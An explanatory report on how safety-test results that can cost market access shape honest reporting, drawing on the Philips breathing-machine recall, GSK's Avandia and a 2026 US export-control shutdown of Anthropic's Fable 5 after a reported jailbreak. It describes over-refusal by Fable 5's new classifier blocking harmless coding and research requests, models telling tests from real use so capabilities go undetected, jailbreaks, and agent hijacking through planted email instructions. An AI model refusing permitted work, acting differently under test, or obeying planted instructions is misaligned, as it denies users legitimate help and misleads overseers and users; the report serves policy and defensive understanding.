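# When Safety Test Results Decide Market Access: Effects on Honest Reporting

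## How can a safety test decide who may sell a product?

In many industries a company may sell a product only while the evidence about its safety looks good enough. Much of that evidence comes from safety evaluations, which test what a product can do or how it fails, and the maker often runs them itself. Each result, good or bad, is called a finding. After a bad finding, the maker can lose its market access, which is the legal and practical permission to sell to certain customers or in a certain country. So the people best placed to find a flaw often have the most to lose by finding it. Makers of drugs, cars and medical devices have faced this conflict for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models began to face it more recently, when governments started acting on the models' test results.

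The Dutch company Philips made breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. From 2008 it packed the machines with polyurethane foam to muffle their noise. Complaints about black particles began to reach its American subsidiary, Philips Respironics, in 2010. US law gives device makers 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, about malfunctions that could cause harm. Reporters at ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the company withheld more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years.

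Philips announced a recall in June 2021. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it covered 3 to 4 million machines, more than half of them in the United States; the FDA later put the worldwide total at 15 million. In April 2024 a federal court barred Philips from making and selling most new machines at its US plants until the FDA confirms in writing that the company meets the rules. Philips has sold in every country except the United States since early 2025, according to HME News, and a question-and-answer sheet from Philips (2026) shows that the US ban was still in place that February.

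Philips, by contrast, said that complaints about the foam were limited, that staff judged them case by case, and that it learned of the problem's potential significance only in early 2021. It also concluded from later tests that the sleep machines should not cause appreciable harm.

An honest report in 2015 probably would not, by itself, have cost Philips its American sales. The court order rested on poor manufacturing practice and on failures to tell the FDA about corrections to devices, and the US Department of Justice's *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics from Manufacturing and Distributing* describes even those claims as allegations only. But in the timeline that Philips (2024) gives, the recall was followed by an FDA inspection, then negotiations, then the ban. A manager deciding whether to report could reasonably see disclosure as the first step towards losing the market, though in hindsight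 the same manager might conclude that the years of silence made the loss much worse.

### Routes from a finding to a market

A finding can change who may sell in five main ways.

| Route | What a bad finding does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Keeps the product off the market until the maker brings better evidence | A regulator, such as the FDA for new drugs |
| Recall | Pulls a product back after sale | The maker, or a regulator that orders it to act |
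| Export control | Stops sales to some or all foreign customers | The seller's own government; in the AI case below, the US Commerce Department |
| Procurement exclusion | Shuts the product out of government purchasing | The agency that buys, or the legislature that sets its buying rules |
| Lawsuits or fines | Makes selling more expensive, and sometimes ends in a court ban | Judges and juries, or a regulator with power to fine |

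Export controls, procurement exclusions and import bans are trade measures, meaning government acts that open or close a market to a seller.

When approval is required before sale, a seller has to produce evidence to enter the market. A drug company that submits no trials gets no licence, though it may still be selective about which evidence it submits. Under the other four routes, the product is usually on sale already, and a seller who finds nothing and reports nothing stays in the market. AI models have mostly been in that position. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into law.

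The routes also differ greatly in speed. Nearly three years passed between the Philips recall and the court's ban, mostly spent on inspection and negotiation. An export control order on Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, and the company announced the shutdown the same day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A developer that fears a same-day order has far less room to plan repairs or argue over test methods than one that fears the slow route, so it has more reason to worry about what a preliminary finding might set off.

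A single finding can also affect a company in several ways at once. Besides the recall and the ban, Philips faced a mass claim by users, which it settled for €1.1 billion without admitting liability for their health problems. *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m* (Darroch, 2026) reported a further agreement in principle with the Justice Department. Investors reacted without waiting for any official, and the shares lost about two thirds of their value after the recall, according to Reuters' *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall* (2026).

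### Who made the finding

How far to trust a finding depends a good deal on who produced it, and on what that party stands to gain.

A company that tests its own product has the best access to it and usually learns of a flaw first, so its findings are likely to be well informed. But it also controls the records, so outsiders should worry that it may not report everything it finds.

Rivals have the opposite motive, because they can profit from bad news about a competitor. Shares in ResMed, which also makes sleep apnoea machines, rose more than 8% in the two days after Philips announced its recall. Rivals therefore have reason to look hard for flaws and publicise them, perhaps with some exaggeration. They have much less reason to publish a comparison that they lose. When a study by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) found that its diabetes drug Avandia did worse on blood fats than a competing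 drug, Actos, a GSK executive wrote that the data "should not see the light of day to anyone outside of GSK". The Senate Finance Committee later sent the executive's email to the FDA. Findings from other companies can matter in AI too. The Commerce Department reportedly acted against Fable 5 after Amazon told the department about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

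Governments also test products from abroad. A public laboratory has the advantage of having no sales to protect, but its government may want to shield domestic firms or weaken a geopolitical competitor, and may also decide whether the foreign product can be sold. Access is also a difficulty. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test the safeguards of Fable 5, an American model, before its launch, with the cooperation of its developer, Anthropic. A foreign developer that expects the results to justify a ban has little reason to cooperate, and the laboratory then has to test whatever it can buy or download.

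### Four points at which honesty can fail

Honest reporting means testing properly, recording the results and telling those who need to know, without selection or distortion. A company can depart from it without saying anything false, through its decisions about whether to test, how hard to test, what to record or whom to tell.

A company may choose not to run a test because it would have to disclose or act on the result, a practice called deliberate non-testing. Philips opened no formal investigation into the foam until 2019, nine years after the first complaints and three years after the first known tests for the company had found the foam breaking down. The delay is consistent with either deliberate non-testing or neglect, which are hard to tell apart from outside. Intent is easier to see at GSK, where Pharmafile reported that an internal email discussed not wanting a head-to-head trial.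 GSK replied that the committee's documents contained no new clinically relevant information and did not show the full extent of its studies.

A laboratory can help a product pass by choosing mild conditions, stopping early, or changing the method until it gets a passing result. Two months after the recall, a Philips engineer texted a colleague that someone at a laboratory the company had hired was "trying to pass the device by any method that would work"; Philips called the testing rigorous and objective. Volkswagen changed the product instead, fitting diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests. The results of AI tests depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. A few simple prompts may reveal no dangerous capabilities even when a skilled team with more time and better tools would find them. AI tests can also mislead when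 everyone involved is honest. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The next decision is whether to record a result as a finding at all. Much of the Philips dispute is about this decision. The company had thousands of complaints on file but had determined that it did not need to send them to the FDA. After the agency got involved, Philips handed them over "out of an abundance of caution". The FDA believes it should have received many of them earlier. If hundreds of separate complaints are labeled, for example, "contamination" instead of "foam breakdown", a pattern can go unnoticed even though no one has destroyed a document.

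Finally, someone has to decide whom to tell about the results. Philips disclosed the foam risk to investors in late April 2021 and alerted the FDA, but it did not tell customers until the recall in mid-June. Money can directly influence this choice. According to Good Morning America, GSK projected that it would lose $600 million between 2002 and 2004 if the poor Avandia results became public.

Keeping a finding from some audiences is not always dishonest, however. Publishing the details of an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing broad insights widely while keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. But secrecy meant to prevent misuse also protects the developer from criticism. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this trade-off for outside evaluators who work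 inside AI companies. Developers may be more willing to admit evaluators who publish nothing, but then no outsider can judge the quality of the review or press the developer to fix what it found.

Some of the four failures are easier to catch than others. Reporters could count the withheld Philips complaints because Philips had filed them, and Senate staff could quote GSK's executives because the executives had written emails. A test that nobody ran leaves much less evidence. The known scandals therefore probably overstate the share of dishonesty that happens at the recording and telling stages and understate the share that happens before a result exists.

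### Products that fail and products that work too well

The foam in the Philips machines led to a failure finding, which is evidence that a product or its safeguards do not work as claimed. Most safety law developed around such findings. A capability finding is evidence that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or finding exploitable flaws in widely used software. The danger comes from how well the model works rather than from a fault, a concern that breathing machines do not raise.

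AI models produce both kinds of finding because of how developers build and sell them. A general-purpose model can write code, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks, and many of those abilities are useful to criminals as well as customers. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as refusals and filters, but these can fail. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. If a tester later gets past such a safeguard with a jailbreak, that is a failure finding, and its seriousness depends largely on what the model can do, since the same jailbreak on a weak model would expose very little.

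A finding that a product failed a test is bad news for its maker with nearly every audience, but a finding that an AI system has a certain capability can alarm a government and impress a customer at the same time, and may also inform competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, assumes that dangerous findings are more common in more advanced projects, so a public warning is also evidence of the developer's progress. An AI developer therefore has a commercial reason to test thoroughly for abilities that sell and less thoroughly for abilities that might bring restrictions, even when the two are nearly the same ability.

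### Why attach consequences at all

The Philips record is a strong argument against governments treating safety evaluations as information only, even if the threat of losing a market discourages honest reporting. By 2018, a Philips engineer was writing to the foam supplier about foam that shed into the air path of a ventilator. In evaluations that began in late 2020, company officials described the risk as "UNACCEPTABLE", but Philips did not announce a recall until June 2021. For years, the company's tests and findings changed nothing for most of the people using the machines.

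Consequences also protect companies that took more care. Philips' main competitor had chosen a different foam, but it could gain little from that choice while buyers didn't know about the problem. The prospect of returning to a market can also justify spending on better testing. Under the decree described in the FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics*, Philips has to hire an independent expert to examine its tests of the replacement foam and send the results to the agency. Anthropic objected to the order on Fable 5 but wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process grounded in technical facts.

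Early findings are often wrong or incomplete. Philips says it based the recall on limited data and assumed the worst case. Its later test results for the sleep machines looked much milder, but three experts whom ProPublica consulted in 2023 disputed the company's reading, and tests on the ventilators were still continuing in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench an ineffective measure by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive data. A company that expects its first result to be read in the harshest way has a reason to delay producing it.

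Part of the answer may depend on what the law penalises. The Justice Department's complaint treated the failure to tell the FDA about corrections as a violation separate from the condition of the machines. Such a rule can punish concealment even if the product turns out to be harmless, and it lets a regulator be more lenient with a company that reports a real flaw early.

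## What happened when a jailbreak report took an AI model off the market?

When the Commerce Department issued its order on Fable 5 in June 2026, officials accused Anthropic of refusing to act on the jailbreak that Amazon had reported, not of hiding it. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was minor.

### Launch, report and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help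 with a cyberattack.

Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak within hours during testing before the launch, and that Anthropic had already published this. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

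Amazon's researchers then found another bypass and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Politico instead reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon has declined to discuss any of these conversations.

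On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. Anthropic did neither, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export control letter arrived that evening. By about 10pm, nobody outside the company could use either model.

### The "is informed" letter and the deemed export

Export controls usually work through published rules that apply to every seller of a listed product. An "is informed" letter is faster and applies to only one company. The Commerce Department uses it to notify the company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The company's competitors can keep selling. In his letter, Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as Reuters reported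 in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The letter also covered deemed exports. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so releasing it to a French engineer in California counts much like sending it to a customer in Paris. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it could comply only by switching the models off for Americans as well.

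Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had this power. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) presents the government's side, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use product they exist to govern. No court ruled on the question, because the customer who sued dropped the case once access returned.

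For anyone deciding whether to report a flaw, the lack of explained evidence in the letter may matter more than its legal basis. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, but did not explain how Amazon's finding related to that risk. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked him what evidence and standards the department had applied, and whether rival models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

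### Two accounts of the same flaw

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, gave the administration's side on X the day after the shutdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic responded through its own posts and unnamed people close to the company.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic and people close to it | Sacks and administration officials |
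|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It was narrow, and weaker models could do the same things | It opened a way to the hacking abilities of Mythos, so it was serious |
| Did Anthropic have a chance to act? | It had 90 minutes and no details of the threat | Officials spent hours asking, and chief executive Dario Amodei refused |
| Why only Anthropic? | Rival models showed the same capability | No rival model had passed the level that Mythos set |

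Anthropic's best evidence is a replication test. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and is an interested party, recently valued at $965 billion and preparing to list its shares. But officials or competitors could repeat the tests fairly easily, so a false claim would have been risky. Security specialists who signed an open letter against the controls also said that other models could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

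The replication does not fully address the officials' concern, because it measured what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, and officials were presumably worried about what a more determined attacker could get with the same technique. A weak model can match a strong one on an easy task but fall far behind on a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but does not describe in its post how far its testers pushed it. The administration did not publicly demonstrate that the bypass led to anything worse.

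Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who read Amazon's report. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had worked with code whose flaws were already public or had been planted by the researchers themselves, and she judged what they got from the model to be ordinary defensive work. Her opinion deserves weight because she co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic picked her and gave her the report. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed the open letter, but her fellow signatories had not read the report when she wrote, so their support is better evidence of how defenders use such models than of what Amazon found.

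Whether Anthropic "refused to fix" the flaw depends partly on how long a fix would have taken. Security experts told the Financial Times, in a story carried by The Irish Times, that repairs of this type take weeks. If they were right, Anthropic could not have fixed the flaw in 90 minutes, or in the several hours that officials describe, and the choice between fixing and withdrawing was in effect a demand to withdraw. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the repair and the talks taking more than two weeks.

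The order may have had causes besides the jailbreak. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which shut its models out of military work. No US business had received that label before. Herrera and Nolan note that Anthropic has challenged it in court. Sacks denied any link between that dispute and the export controls, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote during the shutdown that each day proved him right to have thrown Anthropic out.

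Anthropic and government officials had a separate dispute over who could access the Mythos line. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list that officials had already approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. If so, Amazon's finding may have determined when the government acted more than whether it acted. The episode would then be better evidence of how the government treats jailbreak reports when it already distrusts the developer than of how it treats them in general.

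### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions also regained access. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for these partners, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) pointed out that it was still unclear how exactly Anthropic had addressed the original concern. Fable 5 stayed under the controls even though it was the version with stronger safeguards, probably because officials could vet a list of institutions but not the general public.

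The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented the suing customer, complains in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

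The technical remedy was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block others.

Anthropic acknowledges that its fix, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It had already tuned Fable 5 to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and she seems to have been at least partly right. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that a request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks was blocked. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests it now refuses, so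 outsiders cannot weigh those refusals against the 99%.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Much of the dispute stemmed from the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

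Suppose a tester uses a single prompt to get a guarded model to produce a working attack on one previously unknown flaw in a popular payroll program. No public tool or other model could have produced the attack, and an attacker could do severe damage with it. The tester tells only the developer. The draft scale would apply to this hypothetical example as follows.

| Criterion | Question | Score for the invented finding |
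|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 4, the maximum: expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets or tasks does the technique work? | 0: it works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | High: one prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | 0: a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

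The developer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. With two zeros, the total falls well short of the CJS-4 band, which covers the highest totals. Reviewers may raise the provisional level, for instance when a jailbreak has revealed a new and serious flaw in widely used software, but they may never lower it. The payroll finding would be a strong candidate for a higher level.

If a free model could write the same attack, capability gain drops to zero, scoring stops, and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or widespread the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else could would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner already detects it.

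This rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have does little harm. Anthropic had been making the same argument about Fable 5. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0, and people will doubt the neutrality of a scale written by the companies whose models it grades. Resilient Cyber raises this objection and would prefer an independent body to run the scale, although its author helped found a competing project at the security organisation OWASP. It also argues that a score for the technique alone leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same jailbreak matters far more on a model that controls a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot.

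CNAS proposes a similar test but would have the government run it. Officials would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and only then choose a response, which could be anything from a patch to a shutdown. They would ask how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how many people could obtain the method. If this process had existed in June, officials would have had to answer Anthropic's point about weaker models before the order went out.

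Anthropic's discoverability score could also affect how people report findings. A finding scores lower while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and higher once the technique is public. This is a reasonable way to measure immediate danger, but it gives the developer another reason to prefer private reports, and it may lead outside researchers to think they have to publish a finding for it to be taken seriously.

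### What each party could learn about reporting

The record shows what the parties did in June and what Anthropic then promised. We can only infer how those events will change later behaviour, and some of the incentives conflict.

A developer could easily conclude that cooperation offers little protection. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to government testers and waited for their approval, and the model was still off the market within four days of launch. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, according to Nolan. Anthropic has instead publicly promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. However, it announced these promises on the day it got its models back, under a letter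 that lets Lutnick reimpose the controls if it breaks its commitments. The promises show that pressure can obtain access, but they show less about how hard Anthropic will look for jailbreaks or how readily it will call one "significant".

Developers can draw a different lesson from the government's account, which is to take every outside report seriously in public, even one that looks trivial. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This lesson would encourage developers to respond quickly, but also to block too much rather than argue that a finding is harmless. Security specialists quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* feared that companies would strip out abilities that defenders rely on.

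An administration official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Officials knew what that level was partly because Anthropic had publicly warned in April about what an earlier Mythos model could do. A developer whose next model might reach that level now has some reason to test its hacking abilities less thoroughly, or to describe them more modestly.

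The case is discouraging in some ways for people who find flaws in other companies' models. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic first, as most security professionals would advise, yet within days their report had helped get the model withdrawn for everyone, including defenders who were using it. Independent researchers who depend on such a model may now hesitate to report a bypass. Others may decide that going to the government gets faster results than contacting the developer. Commenting publicly on a report can also bring political attacks. After Moussouris criticised the order, the administration cast her as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but it cannot promise researchers that officials will wait for a fix.

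Competitors saw that a few phone calls could remove a rival's best product in about a day, with no public test of the evidence. Amazon did not necessarily plan this. It competes with Anthropic by building its own AI models, but it has also invested at least $13 billion in the company and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from the ban too. Jassy reportedly spoke about the whole industry rather than Anthropic alone. Still, officials will find it hard to tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one, and no known rule penalises a company that exaggerates. A rival's best reason for restraint may be that restrictions can spread to its own models. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the government's request.

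Agencies in the Commerce Department reportedly approved Fable 5, and days later the department ordered it off the market. If a good result from government testers gives developers no protection, developers have less reason to give them deep access, and the testers may become reluctant to approve anything clearly. Anthropic also says that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. A developer deciding how much to show CAISI will want to know whether officials would consult its testers before issuing another order.

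## Can a government fairly test the products of a rival country?

CAISI, whose researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards, also tests models from China. It can do this without the developers' help because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Other foreign products are harder to access. Britain, for example, needed a dedicated centre to examine Huawei's network equipment. But even when a government can easily access a rival country's product, it may not judge the product neutrally.

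### A tester with two jobs

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. NIST describes the unit's duties on a page titled with its newest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

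Under these duties, the unit evaluates what American and "adversary" systems can do, and it looks for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". So if a foreign regulator barred an American model after it tested poorly, the unit might have to argue against a measure much like those its own tests could support at home.

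This does not mean that the staff distort their results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But they are few and vulnerable to political pressure. CAISI has about $15 million this year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much. No agency or company has to act on CAISI's findings. The White House removed one CAISI head in April 2026 after four days in the job, and the next resigned in July. Political pressure on such a unit would probably affect which results it publishes more than it would affect the scores.

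### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had spread quickly since January. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises it. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

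The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack that plants malicious instructions in material an AI agent will read while it works. For example, an agent asked to summarise the morning's email might read a message telling it to send the user's password to a stranger, and a hijacked agent would do so. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared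 with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. It reported that DeepSeek's models were more expensive than comparable American ones, but it based this on a single American model, which matched DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 benchmarks for 35% less on average.

Lutnick concluded that the results show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. CAISI had tested three models from one company, and its results are not evidence about a French or Canadian model, or about whether buyers can reduce the risks with their own filters.

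### Did CAISI treat the models alike?

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes AI models without the usual refusals, and is therefore hardly neutral about jailbreak tests, but several of the objections are technical and can be checked.

One criticism is that CAISI's evaluation blurs different ways of using DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own app sends users' prompts to servers in China, while someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home sends nothing. CAISI ran downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its tests could not have shown whether the app exposes user data. Hartford is also right that CAISI did not report finding a backdoor or spying.

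The difference between hosted and downloaded models matters more for the security scores. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI must have reached them through a hosted service, where the developer can put extra filters around the model. A downloaded model has only the refusals its developer trained into it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on a model from another Chinese developer, describes CAISI's practice. For the security tests, CAISI ran American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and Chinese models from downloaded weights with nothing added. It warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own hosted services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

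So CAISI did not treat the models alike, but this probably explains only part of DeepSeek's poor result. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 without filters in July 2026. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak. A model can evidently resist these attacks without filters, which DeepSeek's 2025 models mostly could not do, though CAISI may have changed its tests somewhat in between.

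Whether the comparison is fair also depends on its purpose. A company choosing between renting GPT-5 and running DeepSeek on its own servers would face roughly the difference that CAISI measured. Someone judging which developer trained its model more carefully would need to compare the two models either both with filters or both without.

The capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report raise a related problem. CAISI turned off the American models' filters for these tests so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but a reader who combines the tables will see American models that are both very capable, as tested with filters off, and well guarded, as tested with filters on, which is a combination the public cannot buy.

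Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral. CAISI did include one, gpt-oss, but its headline figures do not separate open American models from hosted ones. Outsiders also cannot rerun CAISI's private benchmarks, which is a serious drawback when the tester's government has an interest in the result. Still, CAISI has a good reason to keep some questions secret, because developers may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate their models' scores.

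### Later evaluations and a second tester

CAISI's later reports are drier, and most contain something that a Chinese developer could advertise.

| Model and date of report | Comparison with American models | Where it did well |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI), December 2025 | Behind in hacking and software engineering, even against older models such as GPT-5 | Highest score on one of two mathematics benchmarks |
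| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than the nearest American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Resisted every public hijacking attack |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), July 2026, tested with Britain | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts |

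In 2025 CAISI called DeepSeek more expensive, but CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks and explained how it had chosen GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. A unit that wanted only bad news about Chinese models could have left these results out.

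The 8-month figure comes from a statistical model that treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI estimates each model's θ from its results, converts it to points, and checks how long ago American models reached the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

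Such an estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks go into it. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months older. CAISI fixed its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is good protection against picking the tests that a rival fails. But a tester could still choose, at the start, the kinds of task on which its own country's models are strong.

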